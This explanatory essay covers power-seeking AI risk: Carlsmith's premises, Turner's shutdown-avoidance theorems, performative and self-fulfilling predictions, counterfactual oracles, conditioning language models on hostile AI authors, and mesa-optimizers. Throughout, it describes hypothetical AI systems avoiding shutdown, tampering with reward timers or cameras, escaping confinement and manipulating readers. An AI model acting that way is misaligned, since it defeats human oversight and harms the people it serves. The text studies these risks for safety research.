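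In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) specified three properties of the systems that raise this worry. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately what it would gain from power over people.

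A system can have some of the three properties without the others. MuZero plans, but its model covers only a game, so it has no strategic awareness. A predictor trained on history books might represent the uses of power very accurately without making any plans.

Carlsmith hypothesizes that systems with all three properties will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. He contrasts this with ordinary accidents such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't counteract the cleanup. A planner whose objectives conflict with people's would work against their attempts to stop it.

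He then divides the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Building systems with the three properties becomes possible and affordable.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but look attractive anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek such power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
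5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls it subjective and highly unstable. Someone can think every step is more likely than not and still reach a low total, because six premises at 60% each would give just under 5%.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

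*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a fixed reward in each one. A reward function is a list of those rewards, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms.

They measure how much an agent can achieve from a state s by averaging over many reward functions:

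POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move immediately to either of two states and stay there can pick the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With k states to choose from, its power is k/(k + 1).

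The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1). For example, if a robot can end up permanently in one of three states (switched off, in the office or in the depot), there are six ways to assign the rewards 5, 3 and 1 to those states. "Switched off" gets the 5 in two of them, and in the other four an optimal robot avoids the off switch. With 100 such states and 100 different rewards, an optimal robot avoids the switch in 99% of the assignments.

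The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. It applies when swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and when any other outcome that could be uniquely best shares no states with either set. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also contains an extra outcome that could be uniquely best, then for at least one reward function, more rearrangements favour the larger set than the smaller one.

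These agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent that has shut down can't reach any other outcome. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If moving left leads straight to "game over" and moving right keeps thousands of outcomes available, moving right is optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

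The theorem isn't true simply by definition, because the action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Power is an average of how well the agent can do, so a few large gains can raise it even if a different action is better in most cases.

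### How far the theorem reaches

In this theorem, "tend" refers to a count of rearranged reward functions, not the probability that any particular system will seek power. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and if they give shutdown the highest reward, the optimal policy is to shut down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

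The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to apply to these systems too, but they have not proved it. An agent can also keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's, and they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

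Philosophers have made similar points. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more options later. He finds no such tendency towards the other supposed instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support predictions of catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems have serious problems as evidence that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity.

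These criticisms weaken any forecast based on counting possible goals. They do less damage to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't require randomly chosen goals. A defender can drop the claim about most goals and look at the goals developers actually give their systems. A planner that has to maximise a company's profit over ten years has a direct use for money and computing power, and shutdown would stop it from earning more. Whether it would go as far as disempowering people depends on its abilities, the other plans available to it and how its objective treats harming them, which the theorem doesn't determine.

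### Why predictors and imitators fall outside both arguments

Both arguments apply to systems that choose outputs based on the results those outputs would have. Blacking out half the city would make tomorrow's electricity demand easier to forecast, but the demand forecaster never compares a blackout with the alternative. Because its training records are fixed and it doesn't choose outputs by their results, it gains nothing from testing where its error signal comes from or from staying switched on. However capable it is, it lacks what Carlsmith calls agentic planning.

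An imitator acts, but it copies a person instead of comparing the results of possible actions. Cohen told British lawmakers that imitators would not take over the world. In the interview, he argues that because no human has ever done so, an imitator that did would be making an egregious prediction error. He acknowledges that some AI safety researchers disagree.

The argument also depends on what the system imitates, because an imitator trained on the records of a planner that had seized its camera would do the same.

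The argument also applies to systems that learn their goals from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what people do, infers their goal, and then plans to achieve it. It sees their actions only through a recording device, so it faces a version of the camera problem. It could infer that people acted to bring about good things, or that they acted to make human-like actions appear in the recording. A planner that settled on the second hypothesis would take control of the recorder. Cohen thinks a system might be somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start.

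Developers often want a system to outperform the people it imitates, so they train it with reward as well as imitation. One safeguard is to limit how far the system's action probabilities may move from those of a model trained only to imitate. Cohen et al. (2025), in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*, showed that this limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the imitating model is a Bayesian predictor, one that spreads its probability over every hypothesis it can't rule out.

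In the interview, Cohen illustrates the difficulty with a different method, quantilization, which imitates a person but restricts the results to those that would rank among the person's best, say the top trillionth. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator might give a one-in-a-million probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't rule them out. That is far more than one in a trillion, so selecting the top trillionth makes those actions available to the planner. Cohen et al. also trained a language model with reward and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although they judged the systems of the time too weak to show the exact failure.

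### Why a short horizon weakens both arguments

A short horizon makes testing less worthwhile, as with the planner that counted only five rewards. It also makes slow schemes worth less than honest work. Suppose the planner needs k steps to take control, gets no reward during those steps, and then gets a reward of 1 per step forever. Honest work gives it 0.6 per step. Using the discount factor γ from the previous section, taking control is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ) and honest work is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so taking control is worth more only if γᵏ is greater than 0.6. This requires γ to exceed about 0.995 for a scheme of 100 steps and about 0.9995 for one of 1,000 steps. In both cases, the planner's horizon must be at least about twice as long as the scheme.

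The theorem's conclusion weakens in the same way. At γ = 0, if all rewards come independently from the same distribution, a next state with many onward routes is no more likely to have the higher reward than a dead end, so keeping options open has no advantage.

Cohen points out that a system with a short horizon can still learn from all its past sessions, even though it chooses actions only for the rewards of the current one.

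A cut-off only works if the planner cannot tamper with it. If a planner counts rewards until a timer rings, it can collect more by stopping the timer. Cohen says developers should therefore ask how long the planner would need to break the timer, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world. He is fairly comfortable with a horizon of an hour but nervous about going much longer. Many owners would want a longer horizon, because a planner that ignores everything after the next hour has no reason to do work that produces results next year.

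## What can go wrong with a system that only predicts?

Neither argument about seizing power applies to the demand forecaster, because it doesn't choose its outputs for the effects they will have. But people act on its outputs, and they can do harm with an accurate forecast as well as a wrong one.

### Biased records, unfamiliar cases and bad uses

Dawn Butler, a member of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, asked Osborne whether all datasets are biased, and he said they are. People gather data for a purpose, so somebody has decided what to measure and how to define the categories. A predictor reproduces those decisions because training fits it to the data.

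Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year, and the police send two patrols to the north and one to the south. If each patrol records 20 burglaries, the records show 40 in the north and 20 in the south. A predictor that fits the records perfectly will forecast twice as many burglaries in the north. If the police then assign patrols in proportion to the forecast, the north gets two again, next year's records show 40 and 20 again, and the forecast looks correct.

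Cohen told the committee that bias can also come from a model that is too simple. A system that looks for the quickest explanation of why few chief executives are women may conclude that women don't do that sort of job, because its model can't represent the real reasons. Engineers can try to make a predictor ignore a trait, but he warned that the trait will still have some influence on the predictions if they have measured it poorly.

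Butler raised the case of a black man who spent a week in jail, accused of a robbery in a place he had never been. Osborne said police should not use AI in that way. Mind Foundry, which Osborne co-founded, works with the Scottish police on lower-level tasks, such as picking out relevant text from case reports.

A predictor can also be confidently wrong about a case unlike anything in its training data. Osborne said that in January 2023 ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster. Almost any child could, but that use of a plaster was not in the training data. Chatbots have improved much since then, but training still checks a predictor only on recorded cases. A demand forecaster trained on winters when the temperature never fell below −5°C will still produce a figure for a night at −20°C, perhaps with its usual narrow margin of error.

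Making a predictor more accurate doesn't prevent people from using it to do harm. A model that predicts each household's electricity use would help the grid operator, but a burglar could also use it to find homes that are likely to be empty. Osborne's list of AI's harms included military applications and threats to privacy, and a predictor can contribute to both.

Lawful uses of prediction can also be troubling. Hertford College's page on *Prophecy*, a book by philosopher Carissa Véliz, describes credit scores and hiring algorithms as forecasts that increasingly determine people's opportunities, often without accountability. Véliz argues that people who treat a prediction as fact are obeying it.

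### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast affects what it predicts, because drivers change their routes in response. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their simplified example, a bank charges higher interest to loan applicants it predicts are more likely to default, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default. A later review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), says such effects occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

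Ordinary supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the distribution of examples that results from using the model, and the performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on examples from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, a model can have low performative risk either because it fits its data well or because using it produces data that are easy to fit. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would give the same model.

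Suppose a bank uses default forecasts to set interest rates, and a borrower's chance of default is 16% plus one-fifth of the forecast. The bank trains its first model on loans made before it used forecasts, so the model predicts 16%. When the bank sets rates using that figure, 19.2% of borrowers default. It retrains the model to predict 19.2%, and 19.84% default. The forecasts settle at 20%, which is stable and accurate because 16% plus one-fifth of 20% is 20%.

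The optimal forecast is 10%. With this forecast, the bank charges less interest and 18% of borrowers default, so the forecast is too low by eight percentage points. But its average squared error is 0.154, compared with 0.160 for the accurate forecast, because the outcome is easier to predict when fewer people default. A system that searched for the forecast with the lowest performative risk would therefore be a planner, even though its only actions are forecasts.

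*Outside the Echo Chamber*, a 2021 paper, shows that retraining can settle on a stable forecast that has the highest performative risk. For example, suppose a film's chance of success is 20% plus 60% of the forecast. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25, and every other forecast has a lower error. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would each have an error of 0.20, although both would be false, since the film's actual chance of success would be 20% in the first case and 80% in the second.

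A stable forecast can also harm people. Suppose a model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will die soon, so doctors stop treating them, and they die as predicted. Retraining would leave the model unchanged, even if treatment would have saved some of them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem.

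### The bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. If the announced chance of a run is below 50%, readers stay calm and the real chance is 10%. If it is 50% or more, readers panic and the real chance is 99%. Announcing 10% is accurate, and so is announcing 99%. The expected log losses are

announcing 10%: −(0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.90 × ln 0.90) ≈ 0.33

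announcing 99%: −(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.06

The second loss is lower because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. A system that chose its announcement to lower its loss would announce 99%, which would cause the run and make the forecast accurate.

A system fitted to past data has no such preference, because its outputs could not change the recorded outcomes. If it was trained on ordinary weeks in which the chance of a run was 10%, it will predict 10%. If it was trained on records from a panic, it might predict 99%, and announcing that prediction might start another panic.

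This example simplifies one from *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023). In their version, the real chance rises smoothly with the announced one, and the accurate announcements are 10%, 60% and 90%. If engineers repeatedly retrain the newspaper's system, a forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a system could be safer because its starting point, rather than a goal, determines which accurate forecast it gives.

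They also asked whether a better scoring method could correct a system that does choose forecasts for their scores. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss or squared error, gives the best expected score only to an honest forecast, as long as the forecast can't affect the outcome. But when forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate, as in the loan example. The simplified bank run is an exception because small changes in the announcement don't affect readers. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

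For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small, as long as the forecast's influence is bounded. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them could estimate the other probabilities poorly. They also still reward some accurate forecasts more than others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more outcomes.

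In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that any rule for choosing among several self-consistent forecasts can be used to steer events, so he proposes to remove the choice by having the system report a set of values. For the bank, that set might contain both 10% and 99%.

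### The Predict-O-Matic

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, AI researcher Abram Demski imagines a machine that answers questions about the future and learns by reducing its prediction errors. An engineer in the story points out that the machine's answer is not really separate from the observation it predicts. If the machine computes the probability of an event given its own prediction of that event, it is computing the probability of the event given the event, which is always 1.

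In the discussion below John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to Demski's story, Demski explained how such a machine could come to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Someone might often ask the machine what she will do and tend to do whatever it predicts. At first, it predicts her behaviour as it would anyone else's. Hearing the predictions makes her behaviour slightly more regular. The machine then learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and her behaviour becomes more regular still. The forecasts become self-fulfilling even though neither she nor the machine is searching for forecasts of that kind. Demski added that a machine that learned to anticipate this drift could skip straight to predicting the behaviour it was leading to.

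He also listed several things that could go wrong. The machine might make self-fulfilling forecasts as a by-product, or choose them to lower its error on each question. It might accept larger errors now to make later questions easier. Its forecasts might disrupt useful self-fulfilling beliefs, such as the belief that money will keep its value.

John_Maxwell doubted that any of this would happen by default. He thought the Predict-O-Matic would treat itself as just another object in the world, and that it could not know its own answer while still working it out. Lukas Finnveden replied that training favours whatever makes predictions come true, so if the machine's predictions affect the data later used to score it, training should eventually produce a machine that finds self-fulfilling answers. But he agreed that this probably would not happen to a model trained only on data it could not affect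 and then frozen.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are less confident about the frozen model. It had no incentive to take its own influence into account, because its training data contain no cases in which its predictions changed the outcome. It also had no incentive to ignore that influence, because the data contain no cases in which its predictions should have changed the outcome but didn't. How it generalises therefore determines what it does when someone asks about a future that depends on its answer.

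If such a system did favour predictable futures, it could favour ones in which people are dead, because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, living people are harder to predict.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence its readers. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is a planner whose only actions are its answers. It chooses them to maximise its reward, and would use them to escape confinement if that increased its reward.

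Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows. After the oracle has written its answer, a random device decides what happens to it. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with no reward and then read the answer. Occasionally, they never see it. Instead, an automatic program waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

reward = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, S is a proper scoring rule, F is the outcome and o is the answer. An answer that people read earns nothing, so the oracle has nothing to gain from influencing them. To score well when the answer stays hidden, it has to predict what happens when nobody reads it.

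If the chance of a bank run is 10% when the newspaper publishes nothing, the oracle will predict 10%. In the hidden cases, readers never see the forecast and so can't panic over it, which means a forecast of 99% would have an expected log loss of about 4.15, compared with 0.33 for a forecast of 10%.

This safeguard makes the forecasts less accurate when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if its forecast stayed hidden, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if the forecast was public. For a company that would earn 6 with a hidden forecast, the network learned to predict 6, but the company earned 7.8 when that forecast was public. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but not for the public ones.

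This kind of inaccuracy can be useful in warnings. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong because the measures worked. A counterfactual oracle would forecast the epidemic that follows if nobody reads the forecast. Officials need to know this when they decide whether to act, but the forecast would not show how well their measures will work.

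The design has other limits. The automatic program must be able to check the answer, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. When the first oracle's answer stays hidden, the operators can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If one in 100 stays hidden, 10,000 questions give it 100 scored examples, and the operators never read those 100 answers.

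Two other problems are more serious for very capable systems. First, the argument depends on the oracle being unable to manipulate the program that scores it, much as Cohen's argument depended on whether a planner could control its camera. Second, Hubinger and colleagues point out that other AI systems might predict the hidden answer and show people their predictions, so the answer could influence the world even if nobody read it.

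### Asking for a text from the future

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a danger that doesn't require the predictor to prefer any outcome. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in data like its training data. Users can condition the model by supplying the start of a document, which it continues as if the document were real. To get research that nobody has done yet, a user could supply the title and date of a future paper and let the model write the rest.

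A predictive model may disregard the date given in its prompt. When tested, GPT-3.5 seemed to write as if in the present even when the prompt gave a different date. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. One proposed remedy is to label training texts with their real dates and web addresses, so that users can specify a future date more convincingly.

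A model that predicts what a future paper would say also has to predict who would write it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game probably came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. The more impressive the text a user asks for, the more likely it is that an AI system would have written it. If the most likely author is an AI that tries to manipulate people, the model will predict manipulative text and show it to the user.

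Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to the existence of a hidden, hostile AI that could certainly produce the requested paper. If there is no such AI, people have a one in a thousand chance of writing the paper by the given date. Once the model takes the paper's existence as given, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

About 90% of the papers the system writes would therefore be predictions of what a hostile AI would write. If people had a 50% chance of writing the paper, that share would be about 2%.

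A model that predicts what a hostile AI would write can be dangerous even if its training data contains no text by such an AI and the model is less capable than the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write, even though that person has only human abilities.

There is one small piece of evidence that models attribute text to AI authors. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI writer had written it. The model's later training may have encouraged it to describe itself this way, and the article was harmless.

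They consider several remedies and admit weaknesses in each.

| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Few useful outputs take this form, and the checking may have flaws |
| Describe a world with less AI, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories | A hostile AI may already exist and could have faked the evidence |
| Train only on old data and ask about the past | There is less data to learn from, and the answers are less useful |
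| Describe a world that builds AI safely | Users need a good idea of what safe AI would look like |
| Ask the model how to word the request | That answer might also come from a predicted AI |
| Split the work into many short, plausible requests | More samples mean more chances of a hostile text, and feeding results back in makes the later requests implausible |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and a hostile AI could get people to write what it wants |
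| Ask only for what people could produce | This rules out anything beyond human ability |

Several of the remedies are limited because a description of the world can't reliably lower the probability of a hostile AI author below the model's estimate that a hostile AI already exists. Such an AI could have faked whatever the description mentions. In the example, that estimate is 1%, so a hostile author becomes more likely than a human one whenever people had less than about a 1% chance of writing the text. Hubinger and colleagues also note that asking about the future is more dangerous the more likely hostile AI was to appear anyway.

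Despite this, they consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. They hope it could produce anything a group of highly capable people could in, say, five years, and that this would be enough to help make the next generation of systems safe.

Like Cohen, they think that predicting people is fairly safe, and the danger they describe also comes from a planner, though that planner may exist only in the model's estimate of who wrote the text. But they disagree with him that ruling out planners is enough, because a powerful predictor could reproduce a planner's output even if nobody had built the planner.

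When a model outputs text that it attributes to a hostile superintelligence, the danger depends on the reader. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such text is always fatal. This assumption is deliberately cautious, since a weak model's prediction might contain only a bad argument or faulty code that a careful reader would reject. Checking the text becomes harder as the model improves, and it is hardest for research that no person could have produced.

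## Can a system trained only to predict end up planning?

There are two ways a predictor can come to choose actions much as a planner would. First, people can ask it what someone who succeeded would have done, then follow its answer. Second, training may build a search for good actions inside the network because searching helps it predict. Anyone can work out the effect of the first with arithmetic, but finding a search inside a network takes experiments, and researchers have examined only a few networks closely.

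### Asking for success

The shop's predictor normally repeats the manager's habits. It gives supplier A 69.9%, supplier B 30.0% and C, typing a higher figure into the stock ledger, 0.1%. Suppose the shop now adds a note to each record saying whether the morning was a success, meaning that the ledger showed a full load by ten o'clock. That happens on 50% of mornings after an order from A, on 80% after an order from B, and always after C. The shop can then ask what the manager probably did, given that the morning was a success. This is conditioning, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

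p(action | success) = p(action) × p(success | action) / p(success)

The overall chance of success is 0.699 × 0.5 + 0.300 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.59. Dividing each action's part of that sum by the total gives its probability conditional on success, which is about 59% for A, 41% for B and 0.17% for C. If the shop draws its actions from these probabilities, it will depart only slightly from the manager's habits and succeed on 62% of mornings instead of 59%. Always ordering from B would succeed on 80%, and a planner would pick C and succeed every time.

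It moves much further if the shop asks for something rarer. Suppose the shop asks what the manager did on a morning when the ledger showed 1,000 boxes, which is ten full loads. After an order from A or B, this happens once in 10,000 mornings, when a clerk mistypes a figure. After C it is certain, because C can produce any figure. The probability of C is now

(0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91

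Nobody retrained the predictor or changed its records. C becomes the most likely answer once the requested result follows an ordinary order less than about once in 1,000 times, which is how often the manager chooses C. As the request becomes more extreme, the answer depends less on the manager's habits and more on the effect of each action. A predictor asked for rarer results therefore acts more like a planner, and it takes on the planner's weakness of relying on predictions about untried actions.

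The goal still comes from the person asking. If the shop goes back to asking what the manager would ordinarily do, the probability of C returns to 0.1%.

### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a working method in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, on recorded attempts at a task. Each attempt was written as a repeating sequence of three items: the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. The network learned to predict each action from the items before it.

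To use the network, a person enters a target for the total reward. A program carries out the action the network predicts, lowers the target by any reward received, and runs the network again to predict the next action. Training involves no search and no attempt to raise reward.

One test of the Decision Transformer used a small grid world with three rooms. The agent gets a reward only if it picks up a key in the first room, crosses an empty second room and reaches a door in the third. The training records came from agents that moved at random and succeeded about 3% of the time. With 1,000 of these records, ordinary imitation succeeded in 1.4% of attempts, while the Decision Transformer, given success as the target outcome, succeeded in 71.8%. With 10,000 records, the Decision Transformer reached 94.6%.

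The network did far better than the agents it had learned from because it conditioned on success at every step. It favoured moves that were more common in successful attempts, and these small advantages added up over the whole path. Imitating only the successful records worked about as well, at 69.9% and 95.1%. This qualifies Cohen's reassurance about imitators. A system is limited to what people ordinarily do if it copies their ordinary behaviour, but it can become much more effective than any of them if it copies only their successes.

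The method doesn't always work so well. In the Atari game Qbert, it scored 15 on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. That was slightly below plain imitation and far below the 104 of a standard reinforcement learning method. Chen and colleagues also report that it could sometimes do better than any recorded attempt when they asked for a higher score than those attempts had reached, as in Seaquest.

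The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method's central limitation is difficulty with trajectory stitching, which means combining the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one driver takes a fast road to the bridge and then a slow road to the airport, while another takes a slow road to the bridge and then a fast one to the airport. The best journey combines the two fast roads. A planner with a map could find it by comparing the routes, but a network given that journey time as its target may fail to find it because no recorded driver achieved that time.

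### Why a perfect predictor can make a poor agent

Better prediction doesn't necessarily fix such failures. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a flawless predictor can choose bad actions when people use it as an agent.

They illustrate one with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. If the records come from people who choose at random, those who start with a heart win half the time. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart in a later round. So two-thirds of the winners started with a heart.

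A predictor conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although starting with a diamond is better. If it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds, since no other continuation wins. But its first choice reflects how the random players went on to play, rather than how it would play itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It makes the predictor avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. In this game, the predictor wins two-thirds of the time instead of always.

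The other failure arises when the people in the records knew something that the records leave out. Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and so profits on every trade. The records show only the trades and the profits. A predictor that imitates the trader lacks this knowledge, so it buys or sells at random and loses half the time. Yet it predicts a profit after every trade, because it wrongly treats its own random choices as evidence of where the price is going, as the trader's choices were.

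This failure is called an auto-suggestive delusion. Douglas and colleagues think it can affect language models too. A model that lacks information about who wrote a research paper might output "Maxwell", then treat the name in its own answer as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeat the claim with more confidence.

Neither failure is caused by too little data or too small a network. More records of random card players would still show that winners usually start with a heart.

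### Training on its own results

Both problems shrink when engineers train the predictor further on what happened after its own actions. In the card game, they can let the conditioned predictor play, keep the games it won and train it on those. This time the games that started with a diamond ended in wins, so diamond starts make up half of the wins instead of a third. Further rounds raise the share to two-thirds, then four-fifths, then eight-ninths.

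Douglas and colleagues proved that this process leads to an optimal policy in any game that has a finite number of situations, actions and steps and ends in a win or a loss. The proof requires the starting predictor to give every available action a nonzero probability in every situation.

They also tested the idea on noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, then conditioned it on winning against an opponent that moved at random. When it moved first, it averaged 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After one round of training on its own games it averaged 0.82, and after a second round 0.83.

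A second experiment used a padlock with 15 switches. The experts in the records knew the whole code, but the network could learn only ten of the settings because the other five changed from game to game. Training the network further on its own attempts, including the failures, cut the measured delusion by about seven-eighths, but the share of games in which it opened the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The network no longer predicted that each guess would work, but it still lacked the five changing settings.

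The same process has a less welcome result for the shop. Suppose the shop trains the predictor only on its successful mornings, lets the new predictor choose the actions, and repeats. Each round multiplies the weight the predictor gives an action by that action's chance of success.

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 59.2% | 40.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 81.2% | 0.8% |
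| 10 | 2.0% | 95.0% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

For the first ten rounds, the predictor appears to be learning to order from the better supplier. C then takes over because it always succeeds by the ledger's measure, while B sometimes fails. The calculation assumes that the shop records enough mornings in each round for C to keep appearing. With only 1,000 mornings a round, C might disappear by chance early on and never return.

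Every round still trains the network to match recorded actions, but the records now come from the system's own actions, and the shop keeps the successful ones. The training therefore favours actions for their results. Reinforcement learning also trains language models on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes prefer to leave the two failures in place to limit what a system can do.

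### A search inside the network

Training may also produce a network that searches for good actions even if no one asks it for successful ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how this could happen. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition. It keeps water in the bottle very well, but only because a person searched for a good design.

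Training is a search through possible settings of the network. Usually it finds a network that applies rules of thumb, but it could find one that runs a search of its own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

A simple model shows when training would favour such a network. Suppose training can do a total of P units of work, where one unit halves the number of candidate solutions. The network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Training can divide its work among them, or it can spend f(x) units on building a network that does x units of searching for itself whenever it runs. The amount of work that goes into each situation is then

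(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and a network that can do 10 units of its own searching takes 200 units to build. With five kinds of situation, rules of thumb get 200 units per kind, while the searching network gets 170. With 100 kinds, rules of thumb get 10 units per kind and the searching network gets 18. The searching network does better when there are more than 20 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows why varied tasks might favour search.

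Two other pressures may push a network towards search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general search procedure can be a shorter description of good behaviour than a long list of responses. Predicting people may also encourage search, because people compare options, and a network that can represent someone doing this might reuse the same machinery to choose its own outputs. This second pressure applies directly to a network trained only to predict human text.

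Other conditions work against search. Most developers spend far more computation on training a network than on each run, which favours working out the rules in advance. Limiting the network's time for each output has a similar effect. The authors thought that no system in 2019 contained a dangerous optimizer of this kind, and that nobody understood the conditions well enough to predict when one would appear.

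A network that learns to plan may have an internal goal that differs from its training objective. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door, and nothing else, is red could learn to look for either doors or red things. Both goals would earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red boxes, the agent would go to the doors if it had learned the first goal and to the boxes if it had learned the second.

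### Chess networks that learned from a search

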